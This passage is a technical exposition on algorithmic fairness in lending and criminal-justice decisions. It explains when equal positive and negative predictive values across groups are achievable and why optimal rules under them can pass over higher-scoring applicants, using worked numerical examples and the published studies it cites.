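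Adding a group can never enlarge the common set, but it doesn't always shrink it. If we add to Low and High a group with a base rate of 0.5 in which everyone scores 0.95 or 0.05, the bank can produce every pair that Low and High share in this group too, so the common set stays the same. Middle has the same base rate, but adding it removes every solution. The effect depends on how far apart the extreme base rates are and how well the model separates people in the groups between them. With more groups, the common set is more likely to shrink or become empty, because each group may widen the range of base rates, and each one in between has to span that range.

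Benger and Ligett's three experiments do not show how often this happens with real data, because each compares only two groups.

### Treating everyone in a group alike

So far, the bank has had to accept someone and refuse someone in every group. Benger and Ligett also consider letting it accept or refuse everyone in a group. If it refuses everyone, sufficiency only requires that group's FOR to match the other groups', because there are no accepted applicants to compare.

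Two groups then always have a solution, whatever their scores. The bank can lend to everyone in B and nobody in A. This rule satisfies sufficiency, but only because each decision applies to a single group, which leaves no second group to compare it with. The rule also creates no inversions, since everyone in a group gets the same decision. But it ignores everything about an applicant except her group, and Benger and Ligett call the usefulness of such rules debatable.

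With Low, Middle and High, even this option is unavailable. If the bank accepted everyone in two groups, their PPVs would equal their base rates, which differ. It can therefore accept everyone in at most one group and, for the same reason, refuse everyone in at most one. In at least one group, then, it accepts some people and refuses others, so a common PPV and a common FOR both exist. The base rate of such a group lies between these two values, and the base rate of any other group equals one of them. Since the base rates range from 0.3 to 0.7, one value must be at least 0.7 and the other at most 0.3.

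Middle's base rate of 0.5 equals neither value, so the bank would have to divide Middle into one set of people with an average score of at least 0.7 and another with an average of at most 0.3. But if one set averages 0.7 or more, the other averages at least 0.478. So no yes-or-no rule, even one that uses lotteries or favours low scorers, satisfies sufficiency for these three groups with these scores.

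The argument also shows that treating whole groups alike makes sufficiency easier to satisfy in general. If the bank accepts everyone in the group with the highest base rate and refuses everyone in the group with the lowest, it only has to divide the groups in between. In each of those, the average scores of the accepted and refused members must equal the highest and lowest base rates, respectively. If exactly a quarter of Middle scored 0.9 and exactly a quarter scored 0.1, this would be the only way to satisfy sufficiency, apart from its mirror image. In the case that Canetti and colleagues describe, where everyone in a group has the same score, no rule satisfies sufficiency for three groups with different base rates.

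### Many groups and intersecting groups

A lender that considers several protected characteristics has far more than three groups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the example of a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which makes 2,520 combinations. It warns that adding a thousand or more constraints to an optimisation problem could leave it with poor solutions or none.

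That warning concerns false negative rates, which the bank can always equalise if it may use lotteries. For example, it can lend to a random 40% of every group, which accepts 40% of the defaulters and refuses 60% of the repayers in each. This also equalises the selection rates. The decisions are useless, but they meet the requirement for any number of groups. Random lending satisfies sufficiency only if the base rates are equal. Adding groups can make decisions with equal error rates or equal selection rates much less useful, but it can make sufficiency impossible.

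Research on intersecting groups has mostly studied criteria other than equal predictive value. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), for example, defines fairness for these groups through selection rates and false positives. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues do use predictive values in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026). They treat each combination of characteristics as a separate group and extend predictive parity to outcomes with more than two classes. For yes-or-no outcomes, their version requires equal PPV and equal FOR, which is the same as sufficiency. They measure unfairness by the largest gap between any two groups and note that a gap of zero is mathematically possible but very unlikely in practice. Perfect predictions would achieve it, but with a fixed set of imperfect scores it may be impossible even in theory,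 as it is for Low, Middle and High.

A bank could also require sufficiency across men and women, and separately across ethnic groups, without looking at combinations of the two. Each applicant then belongs to two groups, so the bank cannot choose a rule for one group without affecting another, and overlaying the groups' feasible sets no longer shows whether a solution exists. Canetti and colleagues left the case of intersecting groups open. The bank can use the overlay test again if it treats every combination as its own group, but this is a stricter requirement. If the PPV and the FOR are equal across all combinations, they are also equal across the broader groups, but the reverse does not hold.

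Merging groups can therefore make sufficiency achievable while hiding a difference between them. If Middle and High are equally large and the bank treats them as one group, the merged group has a base rate of 0.6 and passes the two-group test with Low. If the bank refuses only people at 0.1 in the merged group, the PPV there is 0.688 and the FOR is 0.1. The bank can produce the same values in Low, so it satisfies sufficiency on paper. But 52% of the people it accepts from Middle repay, compared with 90% of those from High. Grazioso and colleagues recall that Kearns and colleagues named this kind of problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result. Kearns and colleagues were referring to selection rates and false positive rates, but the example shows that predictive values can be manipulated in the same way.

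Scores do not have this problem, because calibration in many groups is always possible in principle. A score that equals each person's true chance, given everything the bank knows about her, is calibrated in every group the bank can define from the same information. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated in every group of a large collection, including groups that overlap. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, notes that an efficient algorithm can achieve multicalibration and credits it with strong fairness guarantees for later decisions. Those guarantees cannot include sufficiency, since Low, Middle and High all have calibrated scores and no yes-or-no rule gives them equal predictive values.

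Small groups add practical difficulties. The bank needs to know each applicant's group, and Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, acknowledges that this information may not be available. In the survey example, the bank would have to ask about religion and sexual orientation. The bank also has to estimate base rates and scores from few people, so chance makes the groups look more different than they are. Suppose 100 groups all have a true base rate of 0.5 and the bank has records of 25 people from each. The estimated base rates will typically range from about 0.25 to 0.75. If the bank treated these estimates as exact, it would look for a PPV above 0.75 and a FOR below 0.25 in every group, even though the true base rates are equal and random lending would have satisfied sufficiency.

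## Why the best remaining rule passes over higher scorers

If the groups' feasible sets overlap, the bank can usually choose among many pairs of PPV and FOR. Its most profitable choice lets it use a threshold rule in one group, with a lottery at the cut-off if necessary. In the other groups, it usually has to refuse some people while accepting lower scorers from the same group.

### The best pair is on the edge

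Suppose the bank earns the same amount on every repaid loan and loses the same amount on every default. Its profit then depends only on how many loans it makes and what share of its borrowers repay. For a given number of loans, a higher PPV means a higher profit.

Under sufficiency, all groups have the same PPV and FOR, so the accounting identity also holds for all applicants together. If the total number of loans stays the same, a higher PPV again brings a lower FOR. The bank can keep improving both, moving loans between groups where necessary, until it reaches the edge of the common set. Benger and Ligett use this argument to prove that the best pair is always on the edge. They prove the same for a decision maker who wants the groups' error rates to differ as little as possible.

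At each PPV, the edge is the highest of the groups' boundaries. The group with that boundary gets a threshold rule. Any group with a lower boundary could have a lower FOR at the same PPV, so the chosen pair lies inside its boundary, where every pair requires an inversion.

One of Benger and Ligett's examples has two equally large groups. In the first, 30% of people score 0.7 or 0.9 and the rest score 0.5 or less. In the second, 40% score 0.85, 45% score 0.3 and 15% score 0.12. The most accurate rule that satisfies sufficiency has a PPV of 0.80 and a FOR of 0.31. It accepts exactly the people at 0.7 and 0.9 in the first group, and 37% of the second group. Choosing that 37% entirely from the people at 0.85 would give a PPV of 0.85, above the first group's 0.80, so the rule has to replace some of them with lower scorers. If the replacements all score 0.3, then out of every 1,000 members of the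 second group, the rule accepts 334 people at 0.85 and 33 at 0.3, and refuses 66 at 0.85.

### All but one of the groups

Baumann and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. If any rule satisfies sufficiency, the best such rule produces within-group unfairness in all but one group.

The proof starts from equal PPVs. For a given PPV, the bank does best in each group by making as many loans as it can, which means using a threshold rule. The FORs then usually differ between groups, and the group with the highest FOR cannot lower it. The bank therefore has to make fewer loans in every other group, to raise the FOR there without changing the PPV. If it gave these loans to the top scorers, the PPV would rise above the required value, so it has to pass over some top scorers and lend to people with lower scores. For example, it could flip a weighted coin for everyone above the cut-off, which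 would deny loans to some people with very high scores while granting them to some who are barely above the cut-off.

The proof works for any number of groups. Baumann and colleagues add that, as more groups shrink the common set, the required deviations grow and within-group unfairness increases. This is right if the PPV stays the same, because adding a group can only raise the edge at that PPV. But adding a group may also change the best PPV, and then the deviation and unfairness within a particular group can decrease, as an example below shows.

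*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) had already warned that reducing unfairness between groups might increase it within them. The paper defines within-group unfairness as unequal benefits among members of a group, whether or not the benefits go to the highest scorers.

### What happens to Low and High

Suppose Low, Middle and High have 3,000 applicants each, and the bank has the better data on Middle, with 30% of that group at 0.9, 40% at 0.5 and 30% at 0.1. The bank again loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so maximising profit means maximising accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out right.

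With only Low and High, a cut-off at 0.5 gives both groups a PPV of 0.9 and a FOR of 0.1. Accuracy is 0.9 and there are no inversions. If the bank includes Middle and ignores sufficiency, it can keep this cut-off with an overall accuracy of 0.847.

Requiring sufficiency for all three groups makes Middle's boundary the limit for all three, because Low and High can both reach a much lower FOR. One of the most accurate options has a PPV of 0.74 and a FOR of 0.26.

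| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted at 0.9 | 200 of 750 | 900 of 900 | 2,200 of 2,250 |
| Accepted at 0.5 | no applicants | 600 of 1,200 | no applicants |
| Accepted at 0.1 | 50 of 2,250 | 0 of 900 | 550 of 750 |
| Selection rate | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Accepted people who repay | 185 of 250 | 1,110 of 1,500 | 2,035 of 2,750 |
| Refused people who would have repaid | 715 of 2,750 | 390 of 1,500 | 65 of 250 |

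In Low, the bank now refuses 73.3% of the people scoring 0.9 and accepts 2.2% of those scoring 0.1. In High, it refuses 2.2% of the people scoring 0.9 and accepts 73.3% of those scoring 0.1. Accuracy falls to 0.74 in each group and overall.

The bank has no other way to produce this pair in Low. The accounting identity fixes the selection rate at (0.3 − 0.26) / (0.74 − 0.26), or one in twelve, which means 250 loans. For a PPV of 0.74, 185 of these borrowers must repay. If x of them score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, then

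0.9x + 0.1 × (250 − x) = 185,

so x is 200. The bank can choose which 200 people at 0.9 receive loans, but not how many. The same calculation fixes the numbers in High.

The model's scores for Low and High are as good as before. But the model cannot distinguish among the 1,200 people in Middle who score 0.5, which limits the predictive values the bank can reach in that group. To make predictive values equal across the groups, the bank has to make worse decisions in Low and High.

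In Low, the bank makes 480 fewer correct decisions than with the cut-off at 0.5, mostly because it makes fewer loans. Making 500 fewer loans to people at 0.9 accounts for 400 of the 480, and giving 50 of the remaining loans to people at 0.1 instead of people at 0.9 accounts for the other 80.

Inversions can also have a different cause. *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* (Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) studies scores that are calibrated for the whole population but not for each group. Inside some group, a higher score can then go with a lower chance of the outcome, so even a plain cut-off can pass over that group's better candidates. The paper's solution is to merge neighbouring score classes until the order is right in every group, which often has only minor drawbacks in US census data. Merging would not help Low or High, because their scores already rank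 their members correctly.

### Measuring the sacrifice

The number of repayers the bank gives up by not accepting from the top is a simple measure of how far it departs from within-group fairness. As a share of the group, this sacrifice is

selection rate × (best possible PPV at that rate − required PPV).

In Low, the best possible PPV at a selection rate of one in twelve is 0.9, so the sacrifice is 1/12 × 0.16 = 0.0133, or 40 repayers out of 3,000 people. In High, the best possible PPV at a selection rate of 92% is 0.755, and the sacrifice is also 40 repayers. The sacrifice in Middle is zero. For the coin-flip rule in group C, the formula gives 0.5 × (0.74 − 0.62) = 0.06, which matches the 60 repayers lost per 1,000 people.

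The sacrifice is zero exactly when there are no inversions. It depends only on the required PPV and FOR, so the bank cannot reduce it by choosing a different rule with the same predictive values.

*Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich, 2019) proposes two other measures. One divides the lowest accepted score in a group by the highest refused score. This gives 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 in both Low and High, and it would give the same result if the bank had refused just one person scoring 0.9 in favor of one scoring 0.1.

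The other measure starts with each accepted person in a group. It adds up the scores of everyone in the group who scores at least as high as that person and calculates what share of the total belongs to accepted people. The group's result is the lowest of these shares. It is about 0.21 in Low and 0.97 in High, so Low fares far worse by this measure. This reflects a real difference, since 550 of the 750 people at 0.9 in Low can complain that the bank lent to someone at 0.1 instead, compared with 50 of 2,250 in High. The sacrifice is equal because in each group only 50 loans go to people who would not have received them if the bank had accepted the highest scorers first.

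Yang and colleagues also give an example in which adding requirements causes inversions. A committee of four must have two men and two women, and at least one member from each of three ethnic groups. A selector could meet either requirement alone by taking the best candidates from each group. But the highest-scoring committee that meets both, with a total of 373, leaves out the two best women and the two best Black candidates. A slightly different committee, with a total of 372, includes the best woman and the best Black candidate. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest spreading the unfairness more evenly when this lowers the total score only slightly.

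The bank can do this without losing accuracy. Every pair on the edge gives an accuracy of 0.74, because the three groups together have the same base rate as Middle, and moving along Middle's boundary only changes how many people with a score of 0.5 receive loans. These people are as likely to repay as to default.

| PPV | FOR | Loans in Low | Loans in High | Sacrifice in Low | Sacrifice in High |
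| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.720 | 0.236 | 397 | 2,876 | 71 repayers | 17 repayers |
| 0.740 | 0.260 | 250 | 2,750 | 40 repayers | 40 repayers |
| 0.764 | 0.280 | 124 | 2,603 | 17 repayers | 71 repayers |

The pair in the middle row divides the sacrifice equally and has the lowest total. Applicants in Low might still prefer the top row, where the bank lends to 307 of the people at 0.9, compared with 200 in the middle row and 103 in the bottom row. The sacrifice in Low is smallest in the bottom row only because the bank lends to so few people in that group that it has little chance to choose the wrong ones.

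This is why the sacrifice in some groups can shrink when the common set does. Suppose the bank adds a fourth group with a base rate of 0.76, whose members all score 0.9 or 0.1. The PPV must now be above 0.76, which rules out the first two rows. The sacrifice in Low falls from 40 repayers in the middle row to fewer than 20, and there are fewer inversions, but applicants in Low are worse off.

### Where two boundaries cross

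The bank can avoid inversions in both groups, so that nobody loses out to a lower scorer from the same group, by choosing a point where the groups' boundaries cross. The boundaries of A and B, the groups from the first lending example, cross at a PPV of 0.83 and a FOR of 0.37. To produce this pair in A, the bank accepts all 100 people at 0.9 and about 30 of the 400 at 0.6. In B, it accepts all 500 people at 0.9 and about 152 of the 300 at 0.6.

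The bank chooses this exact point because the edge has a corner there, where it switches from A's boundary at lower PPVs to B's steeper boundary at higher ones. If the bank moves from the corner to a lower PPV, each percentage point it gives up lowers the FOR by only 0.15 points, while each point it gains by moving to a higher PPV raises the FOR by almost 1.9 points. For a bank that loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, a point of PPV is worth about 0.25 points of FOR here, so neither move would increase its profit.

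The same holds for many other banks. A bank's break-even score is the score at which lending makes neither a profit nor a loss on average, and it equals the loss on a default divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on a repaid loan. With equally large groups, the corner is the best choice for any bank with a break-even score between about 0.48 and 0.71. For a bank with a break-even score of 0.5, the corner gives an accuracy of 0.708, compared with 0.76 for the shared cut-off chosen without requiring sufficiency.

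The theorem therefore needs a qualification. Baumann and colleagues mention the crossing point as an exceptional case just before the theorem but leave it out of the statement. Baumann also omits it in a 2025 summary of the result.

The exception matters because such a crossing always exists for two groups with different base rates if each group has people at every score from 0 to 1, as Baumann and colleagues assume. At the lowest PPV in the common set, just above the higher base rate, the bank can bring the FOR almost to 0 in the group with that base rate, but not in the other group. At the highest PPV, the other group can reach the lower FOR, so the boundaries must cross somewhere in between. Whether the bank's best choice is at the crossing depends on its gains and losses and on the group sizes.

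With more than two groups, the additional groups generally cannot avoid inversions this way. Two groups' curves often cross, but a third passes through the same point only by coincidence or because the groups' scores are specially related. For instance, Low and High share the corner at (0.9, 0.1), as would any number of groups whose members all score 0.9 or 0.1. Apart from such cases, the best rule under sufficiency creates inversions in all but one or two groups.

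### Which group has the inversions

Baumann and colleagues simulate a bank that earns 7 on each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default. They construct three populations of two groups each, with scores drawn from bell-shaped or skewed distributions between 0 and 1. The base rates are 0.58 and 0.60 in the first population and about 0.4 and 0.6 in the other two. In the third, the group with the higher base rate is a tenth as large as the other. In all three populations, the bank's best rule under sufficiency passes over higher scorers in the group with the higher base rate.

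They point out that this depends on the bank's gains and losses. With a gain of 7 and a loss of 3, the break-even score is only 0.3, so the bank wants to make many loans and accepts a low PPV. At the low end of the common set, the group with the lower base rate has the higher boundary, so it gets the threshold rule. A more cautious bank would choose a higher PPV. If that PPV were beyond the point where the boundaries cross, the inversions would be in the group with the lower base rate.

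The second population shows this especially clearly because its two groups are the same size and their score distributions are mirror images. If the bank earned 3 on a repaid loan and lost 7 on a default, the problem would be reversed, and the inversions would be in the group with the lower base rate, even though the applicants and their scores were the same.

A group can have inversions and still receive more loans. The bank makes 500 more loans in High than it would with the cut-off at 0.5, and 500 fewer in Low. The extra loans in High go to people at 0.1, who benefit, at least if they repay.

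### Better chances, worse outcomes

The bank can always satisfy sufficiency while giving higher scorers at least as good a chance of a loan as lower scorers in their group. Benger and Ligett's mixture of accepting from the top and ignoring the scores does this for every pair in the common set. In Low, it gives people at 0.9 a 26.7% chance and people at 0.1 a 2.2% chance. In High, the chances are 97.8% and 73.3%.

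Some definitions of fairness require no more than this. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) studies a decision maker, such as a loan officer, who must learn over time which applicants are good prospects. It counts a decision as fair if one person has a higher chance of being chosen than another only when that person is the better prospect. The bank's lottery meets this standard within Low and within High. But the bank still rejects 550 people in Low who score 0.9 while lending to 50 who score 0.1. Baumann and colleagues explain within-group fairness partly in terms of chances, but their formal definition applies to the actual decisions, and the lottery violates it.

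Joseph and colleagues also apply their standard to people from different groups, where the bank fails it badly. Someone in High with a 10% chance of repaying is almost three times as likely to receive a loan as someone in Low with a 90% chance.

*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) analyses a method that might seem to let the bank run the lottery without inversions. The bank draws one random number between 0 and 1 for all applicants in a group and accepts everyone whose chance of a loan is at least as high as that number. In Low, there is a 73.3% chance that the bank refuses everyone, a 24.4% chance that it accepts exactly the people at 0.9, and a 2.2% chance that it accepts everyone. None of these results contains an inversion.

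However, none of them has the required PPV either. The PPV is 0.9 if the bank accepts only the people at 0.9, 0.3 if it accepts everyone, and undefined if it accepts nobody. Wu and colleagues prove that the method preserves the similar treatment of similar people but makes the overall results more variable. If the bank drew a new number every month, the PPV and the FOR would approach 0.74 and 0.26 over the years. But the inversions would then be between people who applied in different months, such as someone at 0.9 who is refused a loan in March and someone at 0.1 who receives one in April.

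### Skipping a band of scores

A bank that dislikes lotteries can sometimes use a fixed rule instead. Take the group whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and suppose the bank needs a PPV of 0.7 and a FOR of 0.3 there. It has to accept half the group, but accepting the top half would give a PPV of 0.75. All three rules in the table produce both required values.

| Rule | Whom the bank accepts | Whom it passes over |
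| --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery | 90% of people above 0.5 and 10% of those below | A random 10% of people above 0.5 |
| Skipping the top | Everyone between 0.45 and 0.95 | Everyone above 0.95 |
| Skipping a band | Everyone above 0.4 except those between 0.65 and 0.75 | Everyone between 0.65 and 0.75 |

Each rule loses the same number of repayers, 2.5 per 100 people, but the rules differ in whom they pass over. The lottery spreads the risk of being passed over across everyone in the top half. Skipping the top passes over the 5% of people most likely to repay. Skipping a band passes over 10% of the group, twice as many as either of the other rules, but each of them loses out to someone whose score is closer to their own.

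Fixed rules have the advantage of giving people with the same score the same decision. Wu and colleagues object to lotteries because even the same person may receive different decisions on different occasions. But a fixed rule that skips a band of scores rejects a person at 0.7 however often she applies, while it always gives a loan to a person at 0.45. The rule therefore violates within-group fairness in both chances and outcomes. It also gives applicants a reason to look worse than they are, since someone at 0.7 could get a loan by lowering her score to 0.6.

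The bank could also imitate the lottery with a fixed rule. A method by Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan uses a formula to assign each kind of applicant a seemingly random cut-off. The overall results stay close to those of the lottery, and an applicant who returns with the same details receives the same decision. But Wu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this earlier method gives two very similar applicants different decisions almost as often as if the bank had tossed a coin for each of them.

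With only a few different scores, the bank usually cannot find a fixed rule based on scores alone that gives a PPV of 0.74. In Low, accepting only the people at 0.9 gives a PPV of 0.9, and accepting only those at 0.1 gives a PPV of 0.1. To reach 0.74, the bank has to treat people with the same score differently.

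## Whether equalising only one predictive value avoids the problem

Under sufficiency, the bank has to pass over high scorers because it must match the FORs as well as the PPVs. Requiring only equal PPVs and letting the FORs differ often avoids this problem, but it can also lead a profit-seeking bank to refuse the best applicants in one group.

### As many loans as possible

Suppose the bank has settled on a common PPV. If it earns g on a repaid loan and loses l on a default, then n loans bring in

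profit = (g × PPV − l × (1 − PPV)) × n,

whoever the borrowers are. Baumann and colleagues build their Theorem 3 on this observation. If the average loan makes money at the chosen PPV, the bank wants as many borrowers as it can get in every group. (If the average loan loses money, it wants as few as possible, which means one per group.)

The rule that gets the bank the most borrowers at a required PPV depends on the group's base rate. If the required PPV is above the base rate, the bank accepts applicants from the highest score down until the average score of those accepted falls to the required PPV. No other rule gives more loans at that PPV, so the best rule is an ordinary threshold rule.

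If the PPV is below the base rate, accepting people from the top score down cannot achieve it, because the average of the top scorers never falls below the base rate. The bank should instead start with everyone in the group, whose average is too high, and refuse people until the average is low enough. Refusing the highest scorers first lowers the average with the fewest lost loans, so the best rule is an upper-bound threshold.

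Suppose group C has a base rate of 50% and a bank still makes money at a PPV of 0.4. The bank lends to all 700 people with scores of 0.1 or 0.5 but to only 100 of the 300 with a score of 0.9. Of these 800 borrowers, 320 repay, which gives a PPV of 0.4. No rule with this PPV could avoid inversions, because a PPV below the base rate means that the accepted people have a lower average score than the refused.

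If the common PPV equals a group's base rate, the bank accepts the whole group. If it is slightly higher, the bank refuses a few of the lowest scorers, and if it is slightly lower, a few of the highest. So a small change in the common PPV can reverse which applicants are refused.

### Three simulated populations

Both kinds of rule appear in the three populations that Baumann and colleagues simulate for a bank with a break-even score of 0.3. The scores follow beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1. Beta(3, 2) peaks at two thirds and Beta(2, 3) at one third.

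| Population and group | Scores | Base rate | PPV with cut-off at 0.3 | Accepted under equal PPV | Common PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, group 0 | Beta(1.9, 1.35) | 0.58 | 0.65 | above 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 1, group 1 | Beta(3, 2) | 0.60 | 0.63 | above 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 2, group 0 | Beta(2, 3) | 0.39 | 0.51 | above 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 2, group 1 | Beta(3, 2) | 0.60 | 0.63 | above 0.08 | 0.60 |
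| 3, group 0 | Beta(2, 3) | 0.39 | 0.51 | above 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3, group 1 | Beta(3, 2) | 0.60 | 0.63 | below 0.84 | 0.56 |

The cut-offs barely move in population 1, but in population 2 they move a long way, to the disadvantage of the group with the lower base rate. The bank refuses someone in group 0 with a score of 0.4 and lends to someone in group 1 with a score of 0.1, although neither group has any inversions.

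Population 3 has the same score distributions as population 2, but group 1 is only a tenth as large as group 0. The common PPV drops to 0.56, below group 1's base rate, and the bank refuses everyone in group 1 who scores above 0.84, which is about 12% of the group by the formula for the distribution.

Group size alone causes this switch because the common PPV that is more profitable in one group is less profitable in the other. Moving from the rules of population 2 to those of population 3 lets the bank lend to 53% of group 0 instead of 41%, which raises its profit there from about 1.22 to 1.35 per member, a gain of 0.13. The same move costs the bank about 0.74 per member of group 1. If the groups are the same size, the loss is far larger than the gain. If group 0 has ten members for each member of group 1, the bank gains about 1.3 for every 0.74 it loses, so it gives up lending to the best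 applicants in the small group to make more loans in the large one.

### Equal FOR

The same reasoning applies to a bank that must equalise the FOR, the share of refused people who would have repaid, but can let the PPVs differ. If refusing people at the common FOR is worthwhile, the bank wants to refuse as many as possible. Baumann and colleagues show that in any group whose base rate is above the common FOR, it should refuse people starting with those least likely to repay, which gives an ordinary threshold rule. In a group whose base rate is below the common FOR, it should start with those most likely to repay.

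The second case arises when hardly anyone in a group would repay. The bank would like to refuse the whole group, but then the group's FOR would equal its low base rate, which is too low to match the other groups' FOR. To raise it, the bank has to remove some low scorers from the refused pool by lending to them. Equal PPV can therefore harm the best applicants in groups with high base rates, while equal FOR can harm those in groups with low base rates.

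For groups A and B, equal FOR would change nothing, because the shared cut-off at 0.5 already gives an FOR of 20% in both.

### Detention under three sets of costs

Baumann and colleagues also apply the two requirements to ProPublica's COMPAS data. They train their own model, which predicts reoffending with 69% accuracy. They compare white defendants, whose base rate of reoffending is 0.40, with non-white defendants, whose base rate is 0.49. Each correct decision counts as +1 and each error as −1, except that wrongful detention counts as −10 in the second setting and wrongful release counts as −10 in the third. The table gives the risk scores above which the court detains white and non-white defendants, in that order.

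| Requirement | Errors equally bad | Wrongful detention worse | Wrongful release worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Equal PPV | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.27 / 0.05 |
| Equal FOR | 0.57 / 0.47 | 0.98 / 0.62 | 0.16 / 0.15 |

The rules that equalise only one predictive value are all ordinary threshold rules, so none of them creates inversions, whereas full sufficiency does for white defendants in Benger and Ligett's COMPAS experiment. But several of these rules detain more people in the group that already has the higher detention rate. If wrongful release is worse, then under equal PPV the court detains non-white defendants at almost any risk score, while the cut-off for white defendants nearly doubles. If wrongful detention is worse, then under equal FOR the cut-off for non-white defendants falls from 0.85 to 0.62, and the court releases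 almost every white defendant.

Both requirements tend to push the same way. With a shared cut-off, the group with the higher base rate usually has the higher PPV and the higher FOR. Detaining more of its members lowers both. In lending, this push gives the group more loans, but here it puts more of the group in jail. Baumann and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive, since one would expect a fairness requirement to help the disadvantaged group. (They list one exception, equal FOR with the heavy penalty for wrongful detention, but their own thresholds suggest that they meant equal PPV.)

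The setting with the heavy penalty for wrongful release is also close to producing an upper-bound threshold, because the common PPV of 0.49 equals the base rate of non-white defendants to two decimal places. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz note in *Fair Machine Learning Through Post-processing* (2023) that if that group were much smaller, the best rule would release its highest-risk members and detain the rest. They argue that this is morally troubling because a defendant who is less likely to reoffend has the stronger claim to release.

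Without any requirement to equalise them, the two groups' PPVs are equal in the second setting (0.92) but not in the third (0.42 and 0.50), although the two settings use the same model and differ only in the cut-off. A claim that a tool has equal PPVs, such as Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, therefore means little unless it comes with a cut-off.

### When threshold rules remain the best

A bank would like to know in advance whether equal PPV will lead it to refuse its best applicants. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, give a condition that rules this out. Let c be the bank's break-even score, and suppose it accepts everyone at or above c in every group. The condition is

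lowest PPV of any group ≥ highest base rate of any group.

If it holds, every optimal rule under equal PPV is a threshold rule in each group, with a lottery at the cut-off where necessary.

The condition works because it removes the bank's reason to let the common PPV fall below the highest base rate. To reach such a low PPV, the bank would have to refuse top scorers in some groups or accept people below the break-even score. Raising the PPV to the highest base rate would then increase its profit in every group, and threshold rules are enough to equalise PPV at that level.

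Zeng and colleagues point out that the condition always holds if no group's base rate exceeds the break-even score, c. They expect this where false positives are costly, as in lending, or where few people have the predicted outcome. Lending is a weaker example than it seems, because most borrowers usually repay, so a group's base rate can easily exceed c.

Their proof takes any non-threshold rule with equal PPVs and constructs a threshold rule that also has equal PPVs but a lower loss. The usual method of proof fails because the PPV is a ratio whose denominator changes with the decisions. Requirements without such a denominator are easier to handle. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) shows that group-wise thresholds are optimal for a class of linear requirements, including a limit on the gap in selection rates.

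The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the examples above confirm. It holds in Baumann and colleagues' population 1 (0.63 against 0.60) and in the first two COMPAS settings. It fails in populations 2 and 3 (0.51 against 0.60) and in the third COMPAS setting (0.42 against 0.49), but of these, only population 3 has an upper-bound threshold. The condition does not distinguish population 2 from population 3 because it does not depend on group size.

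Group size enters in a second theorem, for two groups where the condition fails. Call the group with the low PPV the majority. Let t be the cut-off at which its PPV would reach the other group's base rate, and let δ₂ be the share of the majority who score below t but more than δ₁ above c. If the majority makes up more than

2 / (2 + δ₁δ₂)

of the population, then no optimal rule under equal PPV uses ordinary thresholds in both groups. This guarantee is very cautious. With δ₁ = 0.1 and δ₂ = 0.2, it applies only when the majority exceeds 99% of the population, while Baumann and colleagues' small group still makes up 9%.

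The switch can come much earlier, as it does with groups A and B. With the cut-off at 0.5, A's PPV is 0.66 and B's base rate is 0.67, so the condition fails by one percentage point. If the groups are equally large, the bank's best common PPV is 0.79. It keeps its cut-off in B and lends to fewer people in A, without any inversions. But once A is more than about 2.3 times as large as B, so that B makes up less than about 30% of the applicants, the best common PPV is 0.66, and the bank refuses some of the best applicants in B.

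### An algorithm and its tests

Zeng and colleagues turn their result into an algorithm called FairBayes-DPP. It first estimates each person's chance of the outcome, then checks the condition on the data. If the condition fails, it outputs a warning that enforcing equal PPV may reduce accuracy. If the condition holds, it tries a range of cut-offs for one group, finds the cut-offs that give the other groups the same PPV, and keeps the combination with the smallest misclassification loss.

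In simulations that satisfy the condition, requiring equal PPV barely reduces accuracy. One group has a base rate of 0.2, while the other's rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Even at 0.6, the most accurate rule with equal PPV is right 77.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the most accurate rule overall. The algorithm also narrows the PPV gap with little loss of accuracy when it predicts high incomes in census data and reoffending in the COMPAS data.

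In the largest test, a model predicts features such as "attractive" or "big nose" for men and women, using more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Only one of the 27 features, "young", violates the condition. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how often decisions about loans or school places would violate it, since that depends on base rates and the costs of errors.

Later work has mostly avoided the condition rather than refined it. Baumann restated Theorem 3 in 2025 without adding a test of this kind, and Benger and Ligett mention Zeng and colleagues only as an example of work that enforces half of sufficiency. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, allow small gaps between groups and handle several requirements at once. They repeat an earlier finding that group-wise thresholds are optimal for a broad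 family of requirements on ratios. For equal PPV, that finding needs a qualification such as Zeng and colleagues' condition.

However, their own method cannot produce an upper-bound threshold. It searches only mixtures of ordinary thresholds and coin flips, and with calibrated scores no such mixture can push a group's PPV below its base rate. The coin flips can still create inversions.

Jiang and Dobriban's results also hint at the effect of requiring equal FOR, the second half of sufficiency. When they added this requirement, they often found no solution with gaps of at most 0.05. With gaps of up to 0.10 across five groups in census data, accuracy fell from 78% to 57%. They also required similar false negative rates, so equal FOR is not the only cause.

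### Milder or harsher than sufficiency

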